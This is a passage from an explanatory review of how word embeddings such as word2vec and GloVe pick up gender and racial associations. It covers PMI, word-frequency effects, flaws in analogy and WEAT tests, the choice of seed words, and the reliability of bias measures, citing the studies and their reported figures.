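Here X_i and X_j are the two words' totals and N is the total for the corpus. The first part is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. The second part, log k, lowers every entry in the table by the same amount. Levy and Goldberg describe skip-gram as implicitly factorising this shifted table, which means finding two smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, that multiply to give it.

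The factorisation is only approximate, because a few hundred numbers per word can't reproduce a table with a column for every word in the vocabulary. When the vectors are too short, training fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. In Levy and Goldberg's tests on Wikipedia, skip-gram missed the best possible value of its objective by 6% to 39%, depending on vector length and k.

Shi and Liu (2014), in *Linking GloVe with word2vec*, show that skip-gram's objective resembles a specialised form of GloVe's. GloVe's target is the logarithm of the raw count, but its extra terms can make the same correction as PMI. If c_she settles at log 1,000 and c_he at log 2,000, the vectors have to fit log 60 − log 1,000 for "she" and log 20 − log 2,000 for "he", which differ by log 6, just as in skip-gram. However, training sets these terms, and they may not match the logs of the words' total counts.

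### Three to one, or six to one

In the raw counts, "nurse" occurs 60 times near "she" and 20 times near "he", a ratio of 3 to 1. PMI gives 30 to 5, or 6 to 1. The ratios differ because "he" is twice as common as "she" in this corpus, so a word with no gender association would occur twice as often near "he". "Nurse" makes up 6% of the co-occurrences of "she" and 1% of those of "he".

Whether the algorithm has doubled the bias or removed a distortion depends on what the number is for. A program that has to guess the pronoun for a nurse in this corpus should use the raw counts, since three quarters of the pronouns near "nurse" are "she". Someone who wants to know whether the text describes women and men differently should use PMI, because in the raw counts almost every word would look male simply because writers mention men more often. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The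 Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted 11.8 million occurrences of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in English Wikipedia. An occupation that occurred equally often near both would have a ratio of 3.4 to 1 in favour of "she" after the PMI correction.

Valentini and colleagues point out that the gap in how often each group is mentioned is a kind of bias, which anyone can measure by counting words. PMI removes that gap from the measurement and leaves the difference in how the text portrays each group. In the taxonomies' terms, PMI hides a possible representation bias and makes stereotyping easier to see.

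Both ratios follow from the counts by simple arithmetic, without any training, so neither is algorithmic bias in the narrow sense. But the choice between them is a design decision, which word2vec's designers made when they chose how to draw random words. If every word has the same chance of being drawn, fake pairs are equally common for "she" and "he", and skip-gram's target is the raw ratio of 3 to 1. If the chance is proportional to frequency, the target is 6 to 1. Word2vec raises frequency to the power 3/4, so the correction is 2^0.75, or 1.68, instead of 2, and the target is about 5 to 1. Mikolov and colleagues chose this power because the vectors performed better, and the exact strength of many gender associations depends on it.

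This arithmetic also doesn't directly predict a WEAT score, because it relates PMI to the product of a word vector and a context vector, whereas WEAT compares word vectors with each other. Levy and Goldberg write that, intuitively, words in similar contexts should get similar vectors, but they know of no formal proof that skip-gram achieves this, so finding out what training adds requires experiments.

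Researchers can test whether the training algorithm contributes to a bias score in two main ways. They can keep the corpus the same and change the algorithm or its settings. If the score changes, the corpus can't be the only cause. They can also remove the association from the corpus and check whether a bias score remains.

### Same corpus, different settings

*Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues, 2019) tested "direct bias", a measure from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Direct bias is the average absolute cosine similarity between the gender direction and words that ought to be neutral, in this case names of professions. It was 0.08 for the Google News vectors, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took as evidence of bias.

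Mirzaev and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors of different lengths on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles, and also scored published GloVe vectors of different lengths from several corpora. Direct bias fell steeply as the vectors got longer. Vector length changed the score more than the choice of corpus, and even changed whether Twitter or Wikipedia looked more biased.

Longer vectors aren't necessarily fairer. Mirzaev and colleagues also measured the similarity of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of words, and it fell as the vectors got longer, just as the bias scores did. This happens because two random directions in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2 / πd), which is 0.16 for 25 dimensions and 0.05 for 300. A direct bias of 0.08 would be half the chance level with 25 dimensions but well above it with 300. Real word vectors don't point in random directions, so these figures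 are only a rough guide, but they show that a bias score means little unless the vectors' length is also reported.

The order of the professions was much more stable than the size of the scores, at least for vectors with 128 or more dimensions. The WEAT effect size should also be less affected, since it doesn't depend on the scale of the associations, but settings that change some words more than others can still alter it.

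### Same corpus, different algorithm

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, ran the WEAT tests on English Wikipedia vectors from several algorithms, including fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. They also trained GloVe on tweets. The first three columns below differ in algorithm, and the first and last differ in corpus.

| Association | GloVe, Wikipedia | CBOW, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia | GloVe, tweets |
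|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.2 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.16 | −0.28 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) | 1.1 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics with men, arts with women | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.30 | −0.2 (not significant) |

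The associations in the second and fourth rows responded differently to changes in algorithm and corpus. The association for names depended on the algorithm and barely changed with the corpus. For mathematics and the arts, the three algorithms gave similar results on Wikipedia, but the association disappeared in tweets. It is therefore impossible to say in general whether the corpus or the algorithm affects a WEAT score more, even with the same embedding method and the same test.

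Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText may be less sensitive to bias in co-occurrences because it also relies on spelling. That can't be the whole explanation, since CBOW doesn't use fragments of words and its score for names was even lower than fastText's. They also tested dict2vec, which learns from dictionary definitions as well as from Wikipedia. Its score for mathematics and the arts was the highest of the four, at 1.48, which they attribute to the definitions spreading associations from the text to related words.

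The experiment is limited as a test for algorithmic bias because it shows that the algorithms differ but not which one departs from the text. GloVe may have added an association between African American names and unpleasant words, or CBOW may have lost one that was in the text. The word2vec vectors from Google News did show the association in the tests by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, so word2vec can learn it. Deciding between the two explanations requires measuring the association in the corpus itself.

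### Whether skip-gram amplifies gender associations

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, made such a measurement. They avoided WEAT, which they argue overestimates bias, and used the product of a word's vector with a gender direction of length 1. Thanks to the link with PMI, they could calculate what this product would be if skip-gram reproduced its table perfectly. For a pair of words such as "she" and "he", it is a multiple of the score that Bordia and Bowman use for text:

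log( p(word | she) / p(word | he) )

This is the logarithm of the 6 to 1 in the "nurse" example. Any gap between the calculated value and the actual one comes from training. They trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and averaged the result over ten pairs of gendered words. The table gives the average size of the association, ignoring its direction:

| Words | In the corpus | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
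| 164 words that are gendered in meaning, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 randomly chosen common words, such as "speed" | 0.125 | 0.119 |

On average, training left ordinary words about as gendered as they were in the corpus but nearly doubled the gender association of stereotyped words. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where a negative number means female. Individual words varied a lot. "Doctor" was slightly female in the corpus and became less so, from −0.135 to −0.059, and "architect" switched from slightly female (−0.063) to male (0.162).

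Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order similarity. Two words have a first-order association if they occur near each other, and a second-order one if they occur near the same other words. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" can have similar vectors even if they seldom appear together, because both appear in contexts typical of cities. Likewise, the vector for "nurse" may move towards the vector for "woman" both because the two words occur near each other and because they both occur near words about children and care.

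If that is right, the amplification is a weaker case of algorithmic bias than it first appears. The shared contexts are also in the corpus, but the corpus measurement misses them because it counts only direct co-occurrences with gendered words, much as the count of "male nurse" did. The vectors exaggerate the association found by counting pronouns near "nurse", but they may not exaggerate what the text as a whole conveys.

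The choice of words may also have inflated the result. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the stereotyped words from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found by searching another set of word2vec vectors. Words chosen because they stand out in one embedding are likely to stand out more in another embedding than in plain counts. This is less of a problem for the finding that skip-gram doesn't make most words more gendered, because that finding rests on a random sample of words that weren't selected this way. The calculation for the corpus also uses two constants that the researchers had to estimate.

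### Scores from shuffled text

Valentini and colleagues used the other kind of test, starting from an odd pattern in published vectors. In GloVe, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned strongly towards male terms on average, while less frequent words leaned towards female ones. In word2vec, the 100 most frequent words leaned towards male terms. Common words could occur in more masculine contexts, but the algorithm could also be responsible.

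To find out, they shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion, and trained new vectors on the result. They did this five times and averaged the scores. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but made its neighbors random. "Nurse" was no more likely to have "she" nearby than any other word was, so an accurate measure should have found no gender associations beyond noise.

In the shuffled text, the average lean towards male terms still grew with a word's frequency in both skip-gram and GloVe, and it was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in skip-gram. Valentini and colleagues also scored the shuffled text with PMI, calculated directly from the counts. Those scores leaned slightly male at every frequency but did not clearly rise or fall with frequency.

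A word can look male in an embedding just because it is frequent. One proposed explanation is that vectors reflect how frequent a word is as well as what it means. "He" is over three times as frequent as "she", so its vector is more similar to the vectors of other frequent words.

*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), a companion study, tested whether better settings could avoid the problem. The study trained vectors on shuffled text with 78 combinations of settings for GloVe, skip-gram and fastText, and similarity depended on word frequency in every one. Measuring distance instead of cosine similarity did not remove the dependence. Snapshots taken during skip-gram's training suggest how the effect develops. After the first pass through the text, the vectors of rare words had probably moved little from their starting values, while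 those of frequent words had received many more updates. By the last pass, frequency was the strongest pattern in the vectors.

The same study then changed the frequency of "he" in unshuffled text by deleting random sentences that contained it. With GloVe, this could reverse which of two words looked more female. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler". Replacing the gender terms with "African" and "European", or "rich" and "poor", gave similar results. The strongest changes required extreme conditions, however. In the most heavily edited corpus, "she" was about 330 times as common as "he", whereas real corpora are much closer to balance.

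Word frequency can distort a WEAT score when one set of target words is much more common than the other, which is often the case with names. WEAT compares the two sets, so a shift that affects all the words equally cancels out. If the science words and the arts words are equally common, frequency should make little difference to the gap between them.

The shuffling experiments come close to isolating algorithmic bias, since the scores reflect an association that isn't in the text. But the effect still depends on the corpus, where "he" and "she" occur with unequal frequency. Training makes this difference in how often writers mention men and women look like a difference in how they portray them.

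### The frequency of names

The effect has produced a misleading finding about race. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained one word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, then copied it for each area and continued training each copy on 500,000 local tweets. They ran WEAT on each copy with European American and African American names and with pleasant and unpleasant words.

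The apparent link between the scores and local prejudice depended largely on how often different names appeared in the tweets. Areas with higher WEAT scores also had higher average results on the Implicit Association Test for race, with a correlation of 0.23, or 0.22 after the researchers controlled for poverty, education, population and region. But when they controlled for how often African American names appeared in the local tweets, relative to European American names, the correlation fell to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Four other measures of racial attitudes and segregation also lost their significant link with WEAT. Before this control, three of the four had correlated with WEAT in the opposite direction from what would be expected if it measured prejudice. For example, areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment had lower WEAT scores.

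Van Loon and colleagues attribute this to people's known tendency to use positive words more often than negative ones. Vectors group words partly by frequency, so rare names end up near rare words, which are more often negative. African American names are rarest in tweets from places where few Black people live, so WEAT scores show the most bias against Black people there. The researchers conclude that the score was "just a noisy proxy" for the rarity of the names.

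This explains the differences between areas, but not why scores are high or low overall. Some of the association between African American names and unpleasant words may still come from what people write. But there is reason to doubt the score of 1.41 that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found for names in web text, since its size could partly reflect how rare the names are. Rarity could also help explain why the results of the name tests varied so much between algorithms on the same Wikipedia text, if the algorithms treat rare words differently, although Lauscher and Glavaš didn't test this.

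The case also involves more than one type of bias. The shortage of names in the data is a representation bias. The algorithm turns this shortage into an apparent prejudice, which a researcher who trusts the WEAT score then attributes to the people of a city. More tweets mentioning African American names would have lowered the score even if people's attitudes had stayed the same.

### One vector for each spelling

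*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) calls GloVe and word2vec static methods. They give each spelling exactly one vector, and because this is a choice about the model's form, training cannot change it.

"Nurse" is a noun for someone who works in a hospital, but it is also a verb for feeding a baby. Suppose that 25 of its 60 co-occurrences with "she" come from sentences about breastfeeding, and none of those with "he" do. For the occupation alone, the counts are then 35 and 20, and the ratio after correction is 3.5 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. Much of the apparent stereotype about an occupation would come from a different sense of the word. In general, the neighbours of a spelling are a weighted average over its senses:

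p(neighbour | word) = Σ p(sense | word) · p(neighbour | word, sense)

A word's most frequent sense has the largest weight in its vector. The same formula applies to communities of speakers, so the vector for "sick" mostly reflects whichever age group uses the word most in the corpus.

Using a single vector for all of a word's senses is a form of aggregation bias. Suresh and Guttag write that this bias can produce a model that fits the dominant group or one that fits no group well. Similarly, a word vector can mainly reflect the word's most common sense. If two senses are equally common, the vector lies somewhere between them and may describe neither.

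More data about the smaller group would not solve this problem, because it would only change the weights. Suresh and Guttag suggest, among other remedies, letting the model itself account for differences between groups. Van Loon and colleagues did something similar when they made a separate copy of their model for each metropolitan area, which gave each word up to 214 vectors. Their results also show a drawback of splitting a corpus. Each part contains fewer examples of each word, and low frequency distorts a word's vector.

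### Whether bias is a "data problem"

In 2020, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, set off a Twitter debate with a comment that attributed bias to the data. On this view, an algorithm passes on whatever is in its data, so the way to make a model fair is to train it on better data. Suresh and Guttag reply that "not all problems should be blamed on the data", because people also choose the model, the objective, and how to test and use the result.

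For the part about the objective, they take the concept of learning bias from the computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2021 article *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*. One of their examples is differential privacy, a way of training that stops a model from revealing too much about any one person in its data. It limits the influence of individual examples, which weakens what the model learns about small groups more than what it learns about large ones. A model trained with it is less accurate for small groups than a model trained on the same data without it, so the data can't explain the difference.

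Defenders of the data view can answer that the groups lose out only because they are small, and that the same training method would do less harm if each group had the same number of examples. Suresh and Guttag partly agree, since they recommend a more balanced sample as one way to prevent learning bias. The disagreement is then more about which cause people should fix, and who is responsible for fixing it, than about what causes the harm.

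The embedding experiments suggest that both the data and the algorithm can affect bias. The link between mathematics and men disappeared in tweets even though the algorithm stayed the same, which is hard to explain without the data. But the data alone can't easily explain the names test on Wikipedia, where GloVe embeddings showed a strong association and CBOW and fastText embeddings showed none. Researchers who trained only GloVe and changed only the corpus would have attributed the names result to the data, with no way to notice the mistake.

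In the shuffled corpora, which are the most informative case, the tendency of frequent words to look male depends on both the data and the algorithm. It should largely disappear if "he" and "she" were equally common, and PMI calculated from the same shuffled text shows no clear trend with frequency. An engineer could balance the pronouns, which would mean discarding or repeating a large part of the corpus, or could measure associations with PMI instead of vectors. Valentini and colleagues prefer PMI for measuring bias, but it captures only direct co-occurrences and can't detect synonyms, so it may miss associations that vectors would find.

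A question such as "what percentage of the bias comes from the algorithm?" may have no answer. If correcting either the data or the algorithm alone would remove the entire bias score, each accounts for 100% of it. A percentage makes sense only if the two contributions sum to the total, as Ethayarajh and colleagues assume when they subtract the association in the corpus from the association in the vectors.

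## Bias that comes from the test

Comparisons between corpora or algorithms rely on bias scores, which also depend on the formula and words that a researcher chooses. Either choice can create, hide or reverse an association. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) discuss historical, algorithmic and evaluation bias, three types from the 2019 list by Mehrabi and colleagues. They warn against attributing the gender bias reported in embeddings to society or the algorithm, because the tests themselves produce a significant proportion of it.

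### Benchmarks that hide bias and tests that distort it

In the taxonomies, evaluation bias makes a model look better than it is, as with the face benchmarks in which most people have light skin. Suresh and Guttag add that dark-skinned women appear in only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, so the benchmarks did not reveal how badly commercial software performed on this group. If a program were right about 65% of dark-skinned women and 99% of everyone else (these numbers are invented), its overall accuracy on Adience would still be 96.5%. Suresh and Guttag recommend calculating separate scores for each group or using a more balanced benchmark.

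In research on embeddings, "evaluation bias" can also mean a fault in the test for bias. A badly designed WEAT can make vectors look more or less biased than they are. Mehrabi and colleagues define evaluation bias as the use of an unsuitable or unbalanced benchmark, which is broad enough to include a faulty test. Suresh and Guttag's definition is narrower. It requires benchmark data that don't represent the people a model is used on, and a list of sixteen science and arts words isn't a sample of people. But a faulty formula would fit their framework as a flaw in k, the function that calculates the score.

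The standard quality tests for embeddings have the problem that the taxonomies describe. Similarity tests check whether related words have similar vectors, and analogy tests check whether the vectors can complete analogies such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to…". Bolukbasi and colleagues ran three such tests on the Google News vectors, before and after removing the gender direction from words that should be neutral. They also used the vectors to generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and asked crowd workers which ones reflected stereotypes.

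| Test | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (RG) | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Word similarity (WS) | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Share of generated analogies judged stereotyped | 19% | 6% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues present the stable benchmark scores as good news, because the scores show that debiasing did little damage. The same scores also show that the benchmarks don't detect stereotypes, so an engineer choosing between the original and debiased vectors by score would have no reason to prefer the less stereotyped set.

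### Analogies and the forbidden answer

A program solves an analogy by adding and subtracting vectors. In an invented example with two numbers per word, "man" is (1, 2), "woman" is (3, 2) and "king" is (1, 6). Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (3, 6), and the program looks for the word with the most similar vector, which should be "queen". In general, the answer to "a is to b as c is to…" is the word d with the highest value of

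cos(d, b − a + c)

The same arithmetic produced one of the best-known examples of bias in language technology, the "homemaker" analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper.

However, the usual software never returns one of the three words in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, point out that this makes "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" impossible, although it is arguably the answer that unbiased vectors should give. They changed the code to allow the input words and repeated some well-known queries on the Google News vectors:

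| Query | Input words forbidden | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to… | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to… | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to… | homemaker | computer programmer |

The rule against answering with an input word also raises accuracy on ordinary analogies. When Nissim and colleagues dropped the rule, accuracy on a standard set of analogies with one correct answer each fell from 0.71 to 0.21. In most of the failures, the program repeated the second word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king".

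Zhang and colleagues explain this by the closeness of "man" and "woman" in the Google News vectors, where each is the other's nearest word and their cosine similarity is 0.77. If all vectors have length 1, the two are only 0.68 apart, whereas two words with the average similarity of a random pair (0.13) are about 1.32 apart. Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" therefore moves the starting word's vector only a short distance. If the software can't return the starting word, it tends to return one of that word's neighbours.

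Zhang and colleagues tested analogies on 550 pairs of words that have nothing to do with gender, such as "apple" and "apples", by asking "man is to apple as woman is to…". The vectors produced the other word of the pair 22% of the time, and 76% of the time when that word was a plural. These answers are not evidence of gender bias. Zhang and colleagues explain the answer "homemaker" for "computer programmer" the same way, by the similarity of the two words. That similarity is 0.50, which is high for unrelated words, and they attribute it to noise.

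This explains why the answer is a word similar to "computer programmer", but not why it is "homemaker". If only similarity mattered, the answer would be the closest neighbour, and Zhang and colleagues don't show that "homemaker" is the closest. But "homemaker" is the most female occupation on the line from "he" to "she", so the step from "man" to "woman" probably helped to select it. Allowing the input words doesn't make the test fair either. A procedure that returns "king" for women will also return "doctor" for women, whether or not the vectors associate doctors with men. Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases, and object only to using analogies to measure them.

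Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a method that leaves fewer choices to the tester. It starts from "she" and "he" alone and searches the vocabulary for pairs of words whose difference points in the same direction as theirs. The stereotyped analogies in the first table come from this method. The tester still sets two limits, though. Bolukbasi and colleagues allowed the two words in a pair to be at most 1.0 apart and included only the 50,000 most frequent words. When Nissim and colleagues applied the formula to "man is to doctor as woman is to…", it returned "doctors" with a maximum distance of 0.8, "nurse" with 0.9, "midwife" with 1.0 and "woman" with 1.2. With 100,000 words, it returned "gynecologist" at all four distances. The original limit had narrowly excluded "gynecologist", which is the 51,839th most frequent word.

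Researchers also choose which results to report. In 2019, Thomas Manzini and colleagues published the analogy "black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police", but they had accidentally run the query backwards. Their actual result was "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected this and replaced their examples in later versions. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the new examples, several of the reported answers were far from the top of the list. One of them, "warzone" as the Muslim counterpart of "familial" for Christians, ranked 7,172nd on average.

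### A score without a scale

WEAT doesn't exclude any answers, but its effect size has no fixed scale. In the first section's invented example, it stays at 1.67 even if every association is divided by ten. A researcher who reports only the effect size can't distinguish a strong association from a weak one that is equally consistent.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the problem is worst when each set contains a single word. If two target words have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, their mean is 0.08 and each deviates from it by 0.02, so the standard deviation is 0.02. The difference between the associations is 0.04, so the effect size is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2. For any two unequal associations, the difference is twice the standard deviation in size, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, the most extreme values possible.

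This makes it easy to get a desired result by choosing the gender words, as Ethayarajh and colleagues show with objects and animals:

| Words compared | Gender words | Difference in association | Effect size | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | "Door" is more male |
| Door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | "Door" is more female |
| Dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | "Dog" is more male |
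| Dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | "Dog" is more female |

Ethayarajh and colleagues call these results highly significant, with p-values of 0, but this exaggerates the fault. Two words can be assigned to two sets in only two ways, and the formula they use counts only assignments that score higher than the real one. If the count includes the real assignment, as in the first section, the p-value is 0.5. Published tests also use more words. With eight in each set, the effect size can take any value between −2 and 2, and it will seldom be near either extreme by chance. However, the lack of a scale affects tests of every size.

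Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that WEAT can score a neutral word as gendered if the male and female terms differ in frequency, since cosine similarity divides by the length of a vector, which depends on how common the word is. They propose replacing WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA), which is the inner product of a word's vector and a gender direction of length 1. RIPA doesn't divide by the length of the word's vector or by a standard deviation, so if every association were ten times weaker, the scores would be ten times smaller. They deliberately left out a significance test because whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occur together in the corpus, which the vectors don't record.

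### Seed words

Seed words are the words that stand for a group or a concept in a bias test. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused sets from earlier research on bias, and six borrowed sets from psychology or other social sciences. Others used words from the corpus, dictionaries, government statistics or crowd workers, or words chosen by hand. The reasons for a choice were often unclear, and Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list for one paper.

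Some of the sets build in the result a test is supposed to discover. One list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so women will be close to domestic work whatever the corpus contains. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", which makes a prejudice about weight and age part of the definition. In one comparison of surnames, "Harris" and "Robinson" appear in both the Black list and the white list. When Antoniak and Mimno used these lists to define a direction, that direction barely separated the two lists.

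The unpleasant words in the original WEAT are also a mixture, and include "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", which describe misfortunes that may be more common in some groups than in others. If a newspaper accurately and sympathetically reports that a group has a high rate of poverty, vectors trained on it may place the group's names closer to "poverty". That raises the score for unpleasantness even if no writer expressed dislike. This would still be historical bias, but it is different from contempt, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

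To see how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained vectors on Goodreads reviews, 197,000 of romances and 136,000 of history and biography, and measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. One list began with "woman", "women" and "she", another with "lady", "nun" and "heroine", and a third included "nanny" and "socialite". The lists gave consistent results for romances but very different ones for history and biography, so some showed a large gap between the genres and others showed none. Antoniak and Mimno retrained the vectors on 20 random resamples of each set of reviews, so a single unusual training run doesn't explain the disagreement.

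How the words are paired can also matter. Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender direction relies on pairs such as "she" and "he". When Antoniak and Mimno kept the same words but shuffled the pairs, the differences between the paired words' vectors no longer shared one dominant direction. With a published set of words for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the shuffled pairs shared a direction more strongly than the original pairs did, which makes it doubtful that the original pairs isolated class.

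Antoniak and Mimno don't expect anyone to find a perfect list. They recommend that researchers find out where a list came from, check its words for differences in frequency and part of speech, compare it with other lists for the same concept, and publish every word with the reason for choosing it.

### Reliability across words, formulas and training runs

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when something irrelevant changes. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is whether a word keeps its score when researchers retrain the vectors with a different random seed. (A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator and is unrelated to seed words.) Inter-rater consistency is whether different formulas agree, and internal consistency is whether the individual words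 within a test agree. The study averages scores over several training runs before comparing formulas or words, so that random variation in training doesn't look like disagreement between them.

Retraining causes moderate variation, as the ranges in Brunet and colleagues' science and arts scores show. Zhang and colleagues examined the choice of formula and words on the Google News vectors, using 320 occupations and the ten gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues. They tested each pair separately. With a single pair, WEAT's word association and the gender direction give the same score, so they treated these as one measure. They also tested RIPA and a neighbourhood measure, which takes a word's 100 nearest neutral words and subtracts the share that lean male from the share that lean female.

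The table shows how well the measures agreed on whether a word is male or female. The figures are kappa values, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Measure | Between the ten gender pairs | Singular and plural of the same occupation | With the known gender of animal words | With stereotyped traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word association | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
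| RIPA | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

RIPA classified "surgeon" as male with the pair "she" and "he", but as female with "woman" and "man". The word association measure classified "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female, even with the same pair. In the word association and RIPA measures, only about a quarter of occupations had the same gender direction for all ten pairs. The animal words, such as "lioness" and "rooster", have a gender by definition, but the neighbourhood measure classified "bull" as female with "woman" and "man". The traits came from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 psychological questionnaire that lists characteristics people considered desirable in men ("assertive") or women ("compassionate").

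Changing the words affected the results more than changing the formula. The word association measure and RIPA agreed at 0.83 when they used the same word pair, though each agreed less with the neighbourhood measure (0.48 and 0.49). Ethayarajh and colleagues expected RIPA to be robust, and wrote that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would have a negligible effect. When Zhang and colleagues made this replacement, 91 of the 320 occupations changed the gender they were associated with.

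Zhang and colleagues found that changing the word pair moved an occupation's score by at least one standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary in 66% to 71% of cases on average. It therefore seems unlikely that most of these words started near neutral and only just crossed it.

A better defence is that researchers rarely need to use a single pair. WEAT averages over sets of words, and Bolukbasi and colleagues combined all ten pairs because individual words are unreliable. The ten pairs do have something in common, since the cosine similarity between their difference vectors averages 0.5, compared with 0.00 for differences between random words. Averaging should strengthen this common part and cancel some of each pair's peculiarities. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against judging a word by one pair, but weaker evidence against tests with longer lists.

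### Biases that nobody looked for

A test can also mislead because of the questions researchers never ask. In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, David Rozado tried to avoid this by testing many groups against a large vocabulary. He tested seven published embeddings with the Harvard General Inquirer, a list of 3,623 words that people had labelled as positive or negative. He built a gender axis by combining words such as "woman" and "female" at one end and "man" and "male" at the other, then checked whether positive words lay nearer to one end. He did the same for ethnicity, age, class, appearance, religion, sexual orientation and politics.

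Most embeddings placed positive words closer to women and negative words closer to men. GloVe vectors trained on Twitter were the exception. When the axis consisted of first names, five of the seven embeddings were close to neutral. Negative words were also closer to older people, working-class and middle-class people, Muslims and political conservatives. Like earlier researchers, Rozado found that most embeddings associated African American names with negative words.

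Rozado repeated the analysis with 16 other word lists, including the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words from WEAT. The results from different lists had an average correlation of 0.84. But the WEAT list showed no association between gender and pleasantness, unlike most of the larger lists. On religion, it suggested a bias against believers, while most of the others suggested a mild bias against non-believers. Rozado concludes that the WEAT list is too short to measure a general tendency.

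His axes were much more stable than single pairs. In each of 500 trials, he deleted a random quarter of the words at each end, and the average results hardly changed. Even deleting three quarters rarely reversed a result. This supports the view that longer lists make a test more reliable, although deleting words can't reveal a fault that all the words in a list share.

Rozado also reviewed 28 papers on bias in embeddings. Of these, 26 mentioned gender, and 19 of those described bias against women. None considered bias against men, and none reported bias against political views. He suggests that researchers, who mostly work at politically liberal universities, look for the biases they expect to find. He admits that this doesn't explain why they neglected bias against religious minorities, which should have concerned liberal researchers too. Another possible reason is that embeddings capture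 gender unusually well, which makes it easy to study. In Hovy and Prabhumoye's taxonomy, this uneven attention would be a bias of research design, since it arises before anyone runs a test.

Word frequency probably doesn't explain why positive words lean female. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and frequent words tend to lean male in embeddings, so frequency would produce the opposite pattern. It is less clear what the result means. Rozado writes that concern about gender bias against women is "perhaps overstated", because the overall tendency favours them. But the same vectors can associate women with pleasantness and men with engineering. "Physics" and "poetry" can both be positive words, so a measure of positive and negative words doesn't contradict the science and arts test.

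Bolukbasi and colleagues explained in 2016 how a positive association can harm women. They cite the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske, who use the term "benevolent sexism" for crediting women with traits such as helpfulness while still treating them unequally. A link between women and "attractive" can lead to discrimination if it weakens the link between women and "professional". A link with "murderer" could likewise harm men, and Rozado notes that "murderer", "janitor" and "beggar" are closer to men in most embeddings. Adding up positive and negative words doesn't show which of these associations would matter in a given application.

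Negative words are also a mixed category. Rozado points out that "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" both count as negative, although one invites sympathy and the other hostility. He therefore compared his axes with 3,872 pairs of opposites, such as "unintelligent" and "intelligent". The words closest to conservatives were mostly insults to character, such as "narrowminded" and "intolerant", so sympathy for victims doesn't explain why conservatives were associated with negative words. Whether the association reflects what most writers think or only the views of those who write the most depends on the corpus.

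### Agreement with human judgements

The strongest argument for the tests is that their results match evidence from outside the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers to suggest words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are male or female by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". They kept the 100 most common suggestions of each kind and checked whether each word was closer to "she" or "he". The closer word matched the expected gender for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. Using "female" and "male" instead gave 84% and 75%.

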